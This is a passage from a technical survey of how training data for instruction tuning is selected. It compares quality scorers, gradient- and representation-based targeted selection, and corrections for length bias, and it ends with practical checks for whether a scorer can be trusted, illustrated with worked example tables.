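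| ARC | +5.8 | +7.5 | +5.1 | +3.7 | +13.6 |

On Tulu 3, MIG lost no more than 0.7 points on any benchmark with any of the three base models. It also had the highest overall average of the selection methods in all five settings, 2.0 to 3.9 points above random selection. DEITA used the same quality scores on Tulu 3 and lost 30.5 points on HumanEval with Mistral, though chance or training details may explain part of that loss.

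MIG mostly avoided the loss on IFEval that affected CaR and QDIT. MIG and QDIT both used DEITA's scores in this comparison, so the difference between them probably comes from how they measure variety. Chen and colleagues argue that similarity between texts can miss the intent of a complex instruction. For instance, two requests for an essay on the same subject may look almost identical even if only one has a word limit, but a label could record that difference.

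The gains were less even on the other pools. On OpenHermes, MIG lost 4.3 points on HumanEval, and much of its large gain on MMLU came from an unusually weak random baseline. On X_sota, the pool of conversations, MIG was the only selection method to beat random selection on the average of the checked benchmarks (50.6 against 49.7). Without ARC, random selection would lead 47.4 to 45.8.

Some of MIG's advantage also comes from tuning. Chen and colleagues varied the number of labels, the threshold for linking them and the amount of credit passed along the links, using Llama and Tulu 3. They tested each version on the same nine benchmarks from the main comparison. The settings they adopted gave the highest overall average, 55.3. The 15 alternatives averaged 54.2, still above random selection (51.8) and QDIT (53.1).

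Scores on individual benchmarks varied more than the overall average. With 1,629 labels instead of 4,531, the IFEval score fell from 65.1 to 59.0, below the random baseline of 61.0. Without links between the labels, the HumanEval score fell from 57.9 to 49.4, also below its baseline of 51.2. So the gain on every benchmark with Llama and Tulu 3 partly reflects a favourable choice of settings, or luck. A fairer test would choose the settings on one group of benchmarks and measure the gains on another.

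### A different scorer for each kind of task

All of these methods apply the same quality score to every example. If that score underrates good code or short answers, enforcing variety adds more code and short answers to the selection but does not help choose the right ones. *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy* (Mirza, Weber and Küch, 2025) uses different quality scorers for different tasks.

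A small classifier first sorts the instructions into seven categories, including math, coding and factual questions. Its labels matched human labels on 85% of 80 test questions. Sorting can reveal tasks that aren't obvious from a source's name. For example, Mirza and colleagues found that nearly 30% of ShareGPT, which earlier work had treated as general conversation, consists of coding tasks.

The quality score then depends on the category:

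- **Math.** A model trained to check reasoning scores each step of the solution, and the lowest score becomes the score for the whole solution, because one wrong step can ruin the rest.
- **Coding.** A code model judges whether the program works and writes an improved version. The score is the proportion of lines that the two versions share, and it is halved if the original doesn't work. A program that needs changes to two of its ten lines scores 0.8 if it works and 0.4 if it does not.
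- **Writing and brainstorming.** A language model lists the requirements in the instruction, such as a word limit, and a program or another prompt checks each one.
- **Other categories.** Reasoning, factual questions and extracting information from a text still use DEITA's quality scorer.

For writing and brainstorming, the score is:

score = requirements met × (requirements met / requirements stated)

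A response that meets both of its two requirements scores 2, while one that meets three of four scores 2.25. The formula is designed to reward meeting more requirements, but it can rank a response that misses one above a response that meets all of its own.

These scorers also make many mistakes on single examples. The coding scorer judged 70% of a test set correctly. When Mirza and colleagues compared the scores for meeting requirements with IFEval's own results, the correlation was 0.995 for the averages of ten models but only 0.52 for individual responses. The second figure is the relevant one for data selection, which ranks responses one at a time.

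The method multiplies the quality score by a difficulty score, which a separate model predicts from how often 18 language models failed on similar questions. It sets a quota for each category and groups each category's examples into clusters. It then takes the best example from each cluster, provided that example scores high enough. The highest-scoring remaining examples fill any places left.

Mirza and colleagues chose 100,000 of 707,000 examples and trained five base models with 1.7 to 10 billion parameters. On average across the models and 13 benchmarks, their full method beat random selection, DEITA, choosing the longest responses and training on the whole pool. It also gave the most consistent gains across the base models, although training on the whole pool was better for two of them. With Mistral, 50,000 selected examples were enough to beat the whole pool.

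The full method also did better than ranking the whole pool by the same combined score, so the quotas and clusters helped beyond the scores alone. The experiment doesn't show how much the separate scorers helped, because no version used the same quotas with a single quality scorer. There is less evidence on judged benchmarks, which Mirza and colleagues ran only with Mistral. At 100,000 examples, their method did best on length-controlled AlpacaEval but about as well as random selection on MT-Bench.

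Mirza and colleagues' method had no clear advantage on a pool of 366,000 examples that came almost entirely from two categories. They trained Mistral on 25,000 examples chosen from this pool. DEITA made the imbalance worse and their method largely corrected it, yet random selection did slightly better than either, by an insignificant margin. One possible reason is that when a category has few good examples left, filling its quota means taking poor ones as well. They tested only one such pool, so the result may not hold for other imbalances.

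### Adding random examples

Quotas need categories or clusters, and a scorer may have a bias that neither captures. Including random examples offers some protection, even if the developer doesn't know what the bias is. In *Train on Validation (ToV)*, half of the selected examples can be those with the highest scores and the other half can be random.

The imaginary pool of chat and math examples shows the cost. The table compares three ways to choose 5,000 of its 100,000 examples, when the scorer is biased against math by 0.5 points:

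| Selection rule | Math examples | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of the whole pool | 1,300 | 1.00 |
| Half top-scoring, half random | 1,830 | 0.57 |
| Top 5% of chat and top 5% of math | 2,500 | 1.03 |

The random half restores some of the missing math examples but lowers the average value considerably, because random examples are only of average value. Separate quotas for chat and math do better on both counts, but the developer must know which types of example the scorer scores unfairly and be able to identify them correctly. If the bias were against short answers instead, quotas by subject might not help, while the random half would still contain the normal share of short answers.

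*Train on Validation (ToV)* tested the half-random rule with Llama-3-8B on five combinations of pool and target dataset, averaging ten runs for each. Its scores estimate how much an example helps on the target dataset. Sets of 8,192 examples chosen by the half-random rule led to lower loss on new target examples than fully random sets, though the improvement was small when the pool and target came from the same dataset.

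This comparison doesn't isolate the random half's contribution. It also measured a single loss for each target, so it provides little evidence of how even the gains would be across benchmarks.

The paper corrected for a known length bias without changing its score. The score averages a change in loss over the tokens of a response, and an average over fewer tokens varies more. If the changes were independent, the average for a 10-token response would have ten times the standard deviation of the average for a 1,000-token one, so short responses would dominate both ends of the ranking. To prevent this, the method divides the pool into ten length ranges with equal numbers of examples and takes the same number of top scorers from each.

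### Removing a bias from the score

A developer can instead try to correct the score itself. For length, a simple correction is:

corrected score = score − *g* × length

Here *g* is how much the score rises with length on a set of test responses, after controlling for other measured features. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that such a correction can shift the problem to another feature. They studied reward models in reinforcement learning, where a model learns to write responses that earn high rewards.

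In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained with reinforcement learning on a reward model's score minus a penalty for each token. Its responses became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence in its answers and became less accurate on TriviaQA, which tests factual questions with free-form answers. Its accuracy did not change on MMLU, where it only chooses an option. Training without the penalty caused neither the overconfidence nor the drop in accuracy, so reinforcement learning alone was not the cause.

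A similar shift could happen in data selection. Suppose a score is the sum of three independent parts that vary equally: quality, a preference for length and a preference for confident wording. Among the top 5% of examples, each part averages 1.19 standard deviations above the pool's average. Removing the preference for length completely raises the averages for both quality and confident wording to 1.46. Results might then improve on a benchmark that rewards knowledge and get worse on one that penalises confident mistakes.

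The shift may be smaller in data selection than in reinforcement learning, where a model in training can produce responses more extreme than any it wrote before. A selection method can only choose from the responses in the pool. Lamparth and colleagues did not test data selection, so the size of the shift there is unknown.

The correction can look successful in the usual tests because, on the test responses used to calculate *g*, the corrected score no longer depends on length and depends on the other measured features as much as before. The shift appears only once the corrected score has influenced which responses a model writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measure based only on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or makes the results worse. They also found that none of the 30 published attempts they reviewed to correct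 such biases reported enough evidence to rule out a shift.

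## Does choosing data for the target tasks avoid the problem?

A developer who knows what a model is for can choose the training examples most likely to help with particular tasks, instead of scoring them for general quality. This approach needs a few examples of each target task, which often come from the benchmarks' own development questions. It can produce larger gains than a general score, but the gains may still be uneven. The estimates of how much each training example helps can favour some target tasks over others, and abilities outside those tasks don't affect the selection.

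### Similar gradients

An example's gradient has one number for each of the model's parameters, and shows how changing that parameter would change the loss on the example. Training on the example moves the parameters a small step against its gradient. If a target example has a similar gradient, the same step also lowers the loss on the target. For the simplest kind of training step:

change in target loss ≈ − learning rate × (training gradient · target gradient)

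The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, turned this estimate into a selection method. Imagine a model with only two parameters and a target example whose gradient is (4, 3):

| Training example | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a long worked solution | (0.8, 0.6) | 5 | 1.0 |
| B, a one-word answer | (4, 0) | 16 | 0.8 |
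| C, an unhelpful example | (0, −2) | −6 | −0.6 |

With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on A lowers the target loss by about 0.05, a step on B lowers it by 0.16, and a step on C raises it by 0.06. The dot product ranks B first because its gradient is large, although A's gradient points in exactly the right direction. Short responses tend to have larger gradients, and Xia, Malladi and colleagues found that the dot product heavily favoured them and led to markedly worse models. LESS therefore uses cosine similarity, which compares only the directions and ranks A first, but no longer estimates how far the loss will fall.

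LESS first trains the model briefly on a random 5% of the pool, saving a copy after each of four epochs. With each saved copy, it computes gradients for the training and target examples, compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers, and measures how similar the training gradients are to the target ones. It then adds up the similarities across the copies. For the training examples, it uses the update that the Adam optimiser would make instead of the plain gradient. If a benchmark has several subtasks, an example's score is its highest similarity to any one of them. On a pool of 270,000 examples, training on the top 5% often beat training on the whole pool. The target sets were small, with only nine examples for TydiQA, one per language.

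A lower loss on the target examples does not guarantee a better benchmark result. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) sorted a pool into ten groups by distance from the target examples and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each group. When they measured distance with LESS's gradients, the closest group always gave the lowest loss on the target examples. When they used a simple comparison of the texts' meanings instead, the closest group gave better results than LESS's closest group on four of five benchmarks, despite a much higher loss.

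Choosing data for a benchmark can lead to a lower score on that benchmark than choosing data at random. When Ivison and colleagues used LESS to choose 10,000 examples for each task separately, it scored 4.3 points higher than random selection on GSM8K but 7.4 points lower on HumanEval.

### Targets with larger scores

Most developers want one model that does several things well, so they must combine scores for different targets. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* that influence scores, the estimates LESS produces, are larger for some tasks than for others. They used LESS to select from UltraInteract, a pool of reasoning problems, with equal numbers of target examples from seven benchmarks.

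Of the examples LESS selected when it chose 10% of the pool, 32% had their highest influence score on MMLU and only 1% on IFEval. But MMLU did not improve over random selection (64.7 against 64.9), while IFEval rose by 1.5 points. A high influence score was therefore a poor predictor of how much a task could improve.

Dai and colleagues' own method, BIDS, first puts the scores for every target example on the same scale:

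normalised influence = (influence − average over the pool) / standard deviation over the pool

Suppose influence on an MMLU question averages 8 with a standard deviation of 2, while influence on an IFEval prompt averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5:

| Training example | MMLU, raw | IFEval, raw | MMLU, normalised | IFEval, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Q | 7 | 2 | −0.5 | 2 |

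Ranking by the highest raw score favours P, but ranking by the highest normalised score favours Q, whose score is unusually high for IFEval. BIDS then picks examples one at a time, each time choosing the candidate that most exceeds the average of the examples already chosen on any one target. If that average is 1.8 on the IFEval prompt and 0 on the MMLU question, Q exceeds it by only 0.2 on IFEval and P exceeds it by 0.5 on MMLU, so BIDS picks P.

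The next table shows gains over random selection for Llama 3 8B at the 10% budget. MBPP contains short Python tasks, GSM-Plus contains altered GSM8K problems, and MATH contains competition problems. RDS compares the model's internal representations of the examples instead of their gradients.

| Benchmark | LESS | RDS | BIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | −3.1 | +2.2 | +0.4 |
| MBPP | +0.7 | +4.1 | −0.2 |
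| BBH | −3.0 | −1.8 | +0.1 |
| MMLU | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| GSM-Plus | +0.7 | −4.6 | +1.2 |
| MATH | +0.3 | −1.6 | +1.1 |
| IFEval | +1.5 | +0.5 | +5.6 |
| **Average** | **−0.5** | **−0.3** | **+1.1** |

RDS improved programming scores but lowered math scores, so the imbalance is not limited to gradient-based selection. BIDS removed almost all the losses, but its advantage depended on the budget. When it selected 15% of the pool, it lost 0.5 to 1.5 points on MBPP, BBH and MMLU, and its average lead shrank to 0.4 points. Without IFEval, its average would have been slightly below that of random selection.

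### Similar representations

RDS+, the method that worked best for Ivison and colleagues, also compares internal representations. It runs each example through the base model and takes a position-weighted average of the last layer's token states. It then calculates the cosine similarity between every candidate and every target example. To build one training set for several tasks, it cycles through the tasks, each time adding the remaining candidate most similar to any of that task's target examples. Because it ranks candidates separately for each task, it doesn't select more examples for tasks with higher similarity scores.

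RDS+ selected 326,000 examples for seven benchmarks at once from the unfiltered Tulu 2 pool of 5.8 million. Llama 2 7B averaged 50.9 after training on them, compared with 47.5 for random selection balanced by source and 49.5 for the mixture people assembled for Tulu 2. RDS+ beat balanced random selection at every size tested, from 10,000 examples to 2.5 million.

These comparisons don't count the compute used for scoring. Ivison and colleagues assume that a training pass takes three times as much compute as a scoring pass, and they train for two epochs. If examples have similar lengths, scoring the whole pool therefore takes as much compute as training on about 970,000 of them. A developer who wants only 10,000 examples would do better to use that compute to train on more randomly selected examples. Scoring began to outperform random selection for the same total compute at about 326,000 examples.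 A smaller scoring model would need less compute, and Ivison and colleagues found that its selections could still work well.

RDS+ leads less clearly in other experiments. Nayak and colleagues selected up to 10,000 examples from a smaller Tulu 2 pool and found that LESS's gradients worked best for three of five tasks, while RDS+ worked best for GSM8K. On another pool, Dolci Instruct, RDS+ matched or beat LESS. The advantage of targeted over random selection generally shrank as the number of selected examples grew, and random subsets often matched the targeted ones.

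### Help in context

A third way to estimate an example's effect is to put it in the prompt and see whether the model then predicts the answer to a target question better. This needs no gradients, but it assumes that what helps in a prompt will also help in training. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RICO*, noticed that perplexity tends to fall when the prompt gets longer, even if the added text is useless. They therefore compare each training example with meaningless text of the same length:

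contribution = (perplexity after meaningless text − perplexity after the example) / perplexity with neither

Suppose the perplexity of a target answer is 5.0 with no added text, 4.8 after the meaningless text and 4.2 after the training example. The example's contribution is (4.8 − 4.2) / 5.0 = 0.12. Without the correction for length, it would be (5.0 − 4.2) / 5.0 = 0.16. Dividing by the original perplexity keeps target questions with high perplexity from dominating when RICO averages the contributions over 1,020 questions with equal weight.

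Scoring all of Alpaca this way would take 53 million pairings. Yang, Dong and colleagues instead trained a classifier on 4,500 examples to recognise high-contribution examples, and used it to select from the full pool. The classifier takes one example at a time and gives no separate score for each task. Its output is therefore another general quality score, although its training labels were closer to a measure of an example's effect on the model than a grade or a preference is.

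None of the 1,020 questions came from the evaluation benchmarks, so this is a fairer test than choosing data with a benchmark's own questions. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 43.37 over 12 benchmarks when trained on 15% of Alpaca chosen this way, compared with 41.89 for LESS and 40.52 for random selection. Most of the gain over random selection came from IFEval and AlpacaEval, where scores rose by an average of 13.4 points. The average gain was 1.5 points on the four knowledge benchmarks and only 0.2 on the six reasoning benchmarks. Yang, Dong and colleagues chose 15% after seeing that it gave the best benchmark average, which probably inflates the result.

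### Scores adapted to the request

General scores can also be used to target a task. *Learning Multi-Indicator Weights for Data Selection* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to learn weights for eight familiar indicators, including AlpaGasus's grade, DEITA's scores, IFD and length, for a particular task and model. A search program proposes weights and uses them to rank the pool. The model then answers a small set of validation questions with top-ranked examples in its prompt, and its accuracy guides the next proposal. For Llama 3 8B, 200 rounds took about 10 hours on two GPUs, while fine-tuning in every round would have taken about 220 hours.

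The table shows GSM8K results, in percent, when the pool was GSM8K's own training set:

| Starting model | No further training | Whole pool | Random 30% | 30% by learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 38.67 | 58.61 | 50.80 | 55.42 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.08 | 75.36 | 75.28 | 79.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.10 | 64.67 | 61.49 | 65.96 |

The learned weights beat random selection by 3.7 to 4.6 points. However, all three starting models were already instruction-tuned, and further training did not improve Qwen2.5 or Llama 3 on GSM8K under any selection method. Good selection only made their scores drop less.

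The weights varied widely between models. AlpaGasus's grade had a weight of 0.050 for Qwen2.5 and 0.965 for Llama 3, which Song and colleagues take as evidence that good data differs from model to model. The difference may mean less than it seems to, because several indicators overlap and quite different weights could select similar examples. Using a single set of weights for all three models lowered scores by only 0.5 to 1.9 points. Adding a filter for variety lowered GSM8K scores by 0.4 to 4.2 points, perhaps because variety matters less when the pool and the target are both grade-school math.

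DataMaster, the system in *Agentic Instruction Data Selection*, works from a written request such as "Select mathematical reasoning data". Four language-model agents in turn find the relevant subject, write filtering rules, weight four measures of how much the model could learn, and write a rubric for grading the remaining examples. The paper tested DataMaster on six pools of math, medical or programming data with three models, for 18 combinations. Training on the 10,000 examples it selected beat random selection in all 18, by 3.5 to 9.9 points, the best fixed method in 16, and training on the whole pool in 12. Calls to the language model cost about $4 per selection.

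In a test of the separate stages on four of these pools with Qwen2.5 7B, the full system gave the best result in 16 of 18 benchmark comparisons, so the rubric usually improved the results. But the paper tested each model only on the subject of the request, so its results wouldn't show whether a model trained on the math selection had become worse at programming or conversation.

### Abilities outside the target list

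When developers select data based on a few tasks, those tasks become the proxy for everything else they want. Ivison and colleagues tested this by using only prompts from Arena Hard, a collection of difficult chatbot requests, as the targets for RDS+. The table shows gains over random selection balanced by source. The Tulu 2 experiment trained Llama 2 7B on 326,000 examples, and the Tulu 3 experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B on 939,000.

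| Benchmark | Tulu 2, all seven as targets | Tulu 2, Arena Hard only | Tulu 3, all seven as targets | Tulu 3, Arena Hard only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | +2.4 | +16.2 | +7.8 | +12.1 |
| GSM8K | +13.4 | +14.4 | +1.6 | +2.7 |
| HumanEval | +2.9 | −0.4 | −3.4 | −11.5 |
| MMLU | −1.3 | −3.4 | +0.4 | −5.1 |
| BBH | −0.4 | −1.2 | −2.0 | −8.9 |
| TydiQA | +5.6 | +1.1 | +3.3 | −19.4 |
| SQuAD | +1.1 | −6.6 | +2.8 | −21.1 |
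| **Average** | **+3.4** | **+2.9** | **+1.4** | **−7.4** |

On Tulu 2, the chatbot requests worked almost as well on average as targets from the benchmarks themselves. Ivison and colleagues concluded that a good set of targets can produce data that generalises to unseen tasks. The Tulu 3 result is a serious exception, because the same requests gave the highest AlpacaEval result in the comparison but lowered scores on five of the other six benchmarks. The largest losses were on the two reading tests, SQuAD and TydiQA, as they were when IFD selected from Tulu 2. The two experiments with chatbot requests used different pools, base models and budgets, so the reason for the reversal is unclear.

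Experiments on pretraining data also give mixed results. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), data matched to a set of common benchmarks gave the best result on those benchmarks but only the third best on a held-out set, which the paper calls an example of Goodhart's law. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) found better transfer. Data chosen for three tasks beat random selection on those tasks by 1.2 and 1.9 points on two pools, and data chosen for a separate suite of tasks raised results on the same three by about as much. However, the paper implies that data chosen for the three tasks did not help on the suite.

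A loss outside the target tasks can come from the data pool rather than the selection method. In *SAFE-DRIFT*, Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026) chose a quarter of a pool of medical exam questions to improve an OLMo 2 model on the medical benchmark MedQA. Selecting with LESS raised MedQA by 2.1 points but lowered TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, by 6.2. Random selection from the same pool raised MedQA by 3.3 and lowered TruthfulQA by 6.9, so most of the harm probably came from training on medical questions, however they were chosen. Scores outside the target can also rise. When the target was emotional support and the pool consisted of empathetic conversations, GSM8K rose by 6.4 to 8.4 points with every selection method.

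Jung and colleagues address this by specifying the abilities to protect as well as those to improve. Their method uses a set of reference prompts to find which parameter changes would alter the model's answers most, then lowers an example's score if training on it would cause such changes. Suppose the first parameter in the two-parameter model also controlled answers to factual questions. Example B would then lose much of its score, because training on it would change only that parameter.

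This method reduced the drop on TruthfulQA to 3.8 points, but it also reduced the gain on MedQA to 1.5 points. It may not protect abilities that the reference prompts don't cover, so the developer has to choose those prompts carefully as well as the target tasks.

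## How can a quality score be checked before it is relied on?

A developer can find many of a scorer's faults before training a full model on its selections. The checks range from one that needs only the scores and a few labels for each example to one that needs several training runs. A bad result on a check that takes little compute is reason enough to change the scorer or the selection rule, although a good result does not show that the selected data will improve the model.

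### Count what the selection keeps

The developer divides the pool into groups, for example by task type, response length or number of turns, and calculates a retention ratio for each. This ratio is the share of the group kept divided by the share of the whole pool kept, and it equals Le's enrichment ratio. A ratio of 1 means the selection keeps the group at the same rate as the pool overall. In their work on answer divergence, Li and colleagues warn that ranking a whole pool by a single number makes selection sensitive to format, subject and length.

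Suppose a developer keeps the top 10,000 examples from an invented pool of 100,000:

| Group | In the pool | Kept | Share kept | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Type of task** | | | | |
| General chat | 40,000 | 5,600 | 14.0% | 1.40 |
| Math | 25,000 | 1,500 | 6.0% | 0.60 |
| Programming | 15,000 | 1,200 | 8.0% | 0.80 |
| Factual questions | 15,000 | 1,500 | 10.0% | 1.00 |
| Requests with a stated format | 5,000 | 200 | 4.0% | 0.40 |
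| **Length of response** | | | | |
| Under 50 tokens | 30,000 | 600 | 2.0% | 0.20 |
| 50 to 299 tokens | 45,000 | 4,500 | 10.0% | 1.00 |
| 300 tokens or more | 25,000 | 4,900 | 19.6% | 1.96 |
| **Number of turns** | | | | |
| One | 80,000 | 6,400 | 8.0% | 0.80 |
| Two or more | 20,000 | 3,600 | 18.0% | 1.80 |

The selection favours long responses and conversations with several turns. It keeps very few short responses, so the trained model might do badly on benchmarks that expect brief answers.

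The groups overlap, so a low ratio in one group may result from a low ratio in another. Suppose 15,000 of the math responses have under 50 tokens, 8,000 have 50 to 299 and 2,000 are longer. At the rates for each length band, the selection would keep 300 + 800 + 392 = 1,492 math examples, close to the 1,500 it actually kept. The preference for length therefore explains the shortage of math, and a quota for each length band would remove most of that shortage. Suppose the requests with a stated format have 3,000, 1,500 and 500 responses in the same bands. The selection would then keep 308 of them at those rates, but it kept only 200, so something besides length also seems to lower their scores.

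A low ratio is a warning rather than proof of a fault, because the group may contain worse examples. Many of the short math responses, for instance, could be bare answers with no working. Reading 50 of the discarded examples is the quickest way to find out. A low ratio is a concern when the model needs the group and many of the discarded examples are good. AlpaGasus's low retention of coding examples, for instance, was visible before any training. Ratios for small groups are less reliable. In a group of 100, a random 10% selection could easily keep from 4 to 16 examples, which gives ratios from 0.4 to 1.6.

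Software can also produce ratios close to zero. By default, OpenDataArena's Ask-LLM tool cuts text at 2,048 tokens and assigns −100 to edge cases such as truncation, while ordinary scores run from about −10 to 0. A developer who overlooks this could discard the longest examples whatever their quality. Ties at the cut-off are also worth counting. One classifier in the same collection gives only the scores 0, 1 and 2, so it cannot rank examples that share a score.

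### Change the format and score again

Retention ratios can't show whether a score favors long responses or the explanations that long responses often contain. Scoring short and long versions of the same responses can separate the two, and a few hundred edited responses from the pool are enough for a first check. *DynaCF* (2026), a paper on reward models that rely on superficial features, uses two kinds of edit. One shortens redundant text while keeping the main answer, and the other makes headings, lists, emphasis and spacing uniform.

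Automatic edits can damage the content, so *DynaCF* discards those that fail a set of checks. In structured domains, for example, an edit must keep every number in the original response, which protects equations and test cases. If no edit passes, the method treats the example as if its score did not depend on format or length. A developer checking a scorer should count such examples separately, because having no usable edit is not evidence that the scorer is unbiased.

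Any rewording may move a score slightly. The developer can measure this effect with a paraphrase that keeps the same length and format, then compare the effects of other changes with it. Varying one feature at a time, among those Shinoda and colleagues measured, also helps.

The importance of a change in score depends on the spread of scores and the share of the pool being selected. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, and adding headings and bold text raises a score by 0.3 standard deviations. If 10% of the pool is selected, this formatting raises a randomly chosen example's chance of selection from 10% to 16%. If 1% is selected, the chance rises from 1% to 2.1%. A shift of this size is a bad result because the edit doesn't change any words.

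### Compare the ranking with a different scorer's

Edits test only the features that a developer thinks to change. Ranking the same pool with a second scorer can reveal other features that affect the score, if that scorer learned from different data. Two models that imitate ChatGPT's grades probably share many faults, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

One way to check a quality score is to compare its ranking of the pool with the ranking from OpenDataArena's cleanliness scorer, a small model trained on about 747,000 texts rated by Llama 3.3 70B. The cleanliness scorer measures formatting and completeness but not substance, so if the two rankings are nearly the same, the quality score may mostly reflect tidy presentation.

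For two selections, a simple measure of agreement is:

overlap = examples in both selections / examples in at least one

Two unrelated selections of 10% of a pool would be expected to overlap by about 0.05. *SPICE* (2026) compared its selection of about 10% of a pool with those of other methods. The overlap was 0.47 with a closely related method, 0.08 with SelectIT, 0.05 with random selection, 0.02 with IFD and 0.01 with LESS. IFD and LESS shared fewer examples with *SPICE* than a random selection did, although all three methods are meant to find useful training data.

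Low overlap between two scorers doesn't show which one is wrong. The developer can take examples that one scorer puts in the top 10% and the other in the bottom half, then read a sample without seeing the scores. If the examples a scorer rejects are mostly correct and useful but share a trait, such as short answers, that scorer is wrong.

### Do higher scores mean better training data?

A scorer could pass all of these checks and still fail to predict which data improves a model. In *DataPrep-Bench*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions for whole datasets. For each of six subjects, they fine-tuned three base models on each of 8 to 14 public datasets and tested the models on benchmarks for that subject. They then correlated the results with 18 metrics, averaging the scores of individual examples where necessary.

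The table gives the absolute value of each metric's average correlation across the three base models. DAS, Liang and colleagues' own metric, measures how closely a dataset resembles a trusted one in the same subject. Superfiltering is the follow-up to IFD.

| Metric | General | Math | Science | Medicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
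| Reward model | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| DEITA quality | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Superfiltering | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Perplexity | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| *Number of datasets* | *14* | *10* | *9* | *8* | *8* | *8* |

The correlation between a quality score and results can change sign with the base model. In law, DEITA's correlations for the three models had magnitudes of 0.46, 0.59 and 0.24 but averaged 0.04, so one must have the opposite sign to the other two. For at least one model, datasets with higher scores therefore gave worse results. Liang and colleagues found similar reversals for other metrics and concluded that a quality score cannot replace knowing how close a dataset is to the target subject.

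These samples are small. With eight datasets, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so the reversal in law could be due to chance. The design also favours DAS. For instance, the math comparison mixed three math datasets with seven general ones, so a metric that merely recognised math would do well. A correlation across datasets is also only indirect evidence of how well a scorer ranks examples within one pool.

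*OpenDataArena* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 120 datasets on 22 benchmarks and found that the same feature can predict opposite results on different tasks. A dataset's average response length had a rank correlation of 0.81 with math results but −0.29 with programming results. Long math responses often contain step-by-step reasoning, which may be what helps. A scorer that favours length would still tend to pick good datasets for math and poor ones for programming.

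The evidence for individual examples is more limited. *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) studied news-topic and sentiment classifiers in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba (eight combinations of task and language). A Qwen model wrote labelled examples, and a larger Qwen model judged whether the labels were correct. Five selection methods each kept 64 of these examples. The researchers added 64 examples from existing datasets to each set, then trained a small classifier on it.

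Within each combination, they ranked the five methods by the share of labels judged correct and by the classifier's results. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.04. Macro-F1, a measure of accuracy across classes, averaged 0.163 for the method with the most correct labels (90.4%) and 0.167 for keeping the first 64 examples, although only 76.7% of those examples' labels were judged correct. An AlpaGasus-style selection did best, at 0.202.

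This is weak evidence that judged quality is useless. Correlations over five methods vary a lot by chance, and Ha Xuan and colleagues used a single random seed. In three of the eight combinations, most of the classifiers had identical, poor results. The correlation between judged correctness and each method's average result was 0.10 across all eight combinations, but 0.50 without those three. Also, the researchers trained classifiers, not models that write answers.

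Correcting a score for known biases may make it more predictive. *SynQuE* (Chen and Zhong, 2025) ranked model-written datasets with a score called LENS. One language model describes how a dataset differs from a small sample of real inputs, and another rates how likely each example is to be real. The ratings depended on the order in which the first model compared the datasets, on whether the question was about the real or the synthetic one, and on the second model's bias toward certain values. Chen and Zhong therefore collected four ratings per example and adjusted them for these effects.

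The table shows rank correlations between the score and task results with a 32-billion-parameter rater:

| Task | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Database queries: computer students | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Database queries: app store | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Database queries: movies | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Image classification, average of three sets | −0.04 | 0.08 |
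| Web navigation | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The correction usually strengthened the correlation but weakened it for two of the three databases. It also made no practical difference when choosing data for database queries, where the three datasets with the highest corrected scores gave an average accuracy of 42.0%, compared with 42.1% for the raw scores. In the sentiment test, which compared 32 datasets of 998 examples each, a simple measure of variety (correlation 0.68) predicted results better than either version of LENS. The correction did not address length or formatting, so the experiment does not show whether removing those preferences would help.

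### Run a small training trial

The most direct check is to compare models trained on a small selected set with models trained on several random sets of the same size. For example, five runs could use different random sets, and two could use the selected set with different seeds. With 10,000 examples per run, all seven would cost about $21, not counting evaluation, based on Diddee and Ippolito's estimate for Alpaca.

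The developer should choose the benchmarks in advance, include both judged and checked ones, and report every result. The figures in this table are invented. The last column shows the smallest difference between one selected run and the average of five random runs that would be significant at the 5% level, which is about three times the standard deviation of the random runs.

| Benchmark | Random average | Standard deviation | Selected | Gain | Difference needed |
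|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 15.0 | 0.7 | 25.0 | +10.0 | 2.2 |
| GSM8K | 59.5 | 1.1 | 58.7 | −0.8 | 3.5 |
| HumanEval | 42.7 | 1.9 | 39.0 | −3.7 | 5.9 |
| IFEval | 50.3 | 0.9 | 44.8 | −5.5 | 2.6 |
| MMLU | 62.1 | 0.2 | 62.6 | +0.5 | 0.7 |

The average gain is only 0.1 points, and the worst result is a clear loss of 5.5 points on IFEval. That is bad for a model that has to follow exact requirements, however good its chat answers are. The HumanEval loss might be due to chance, and more runs would be needed to tell. With five benchmarks, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one difference will look significant when nothing has changed, so a result only just past the significance threshold is worth repeating.

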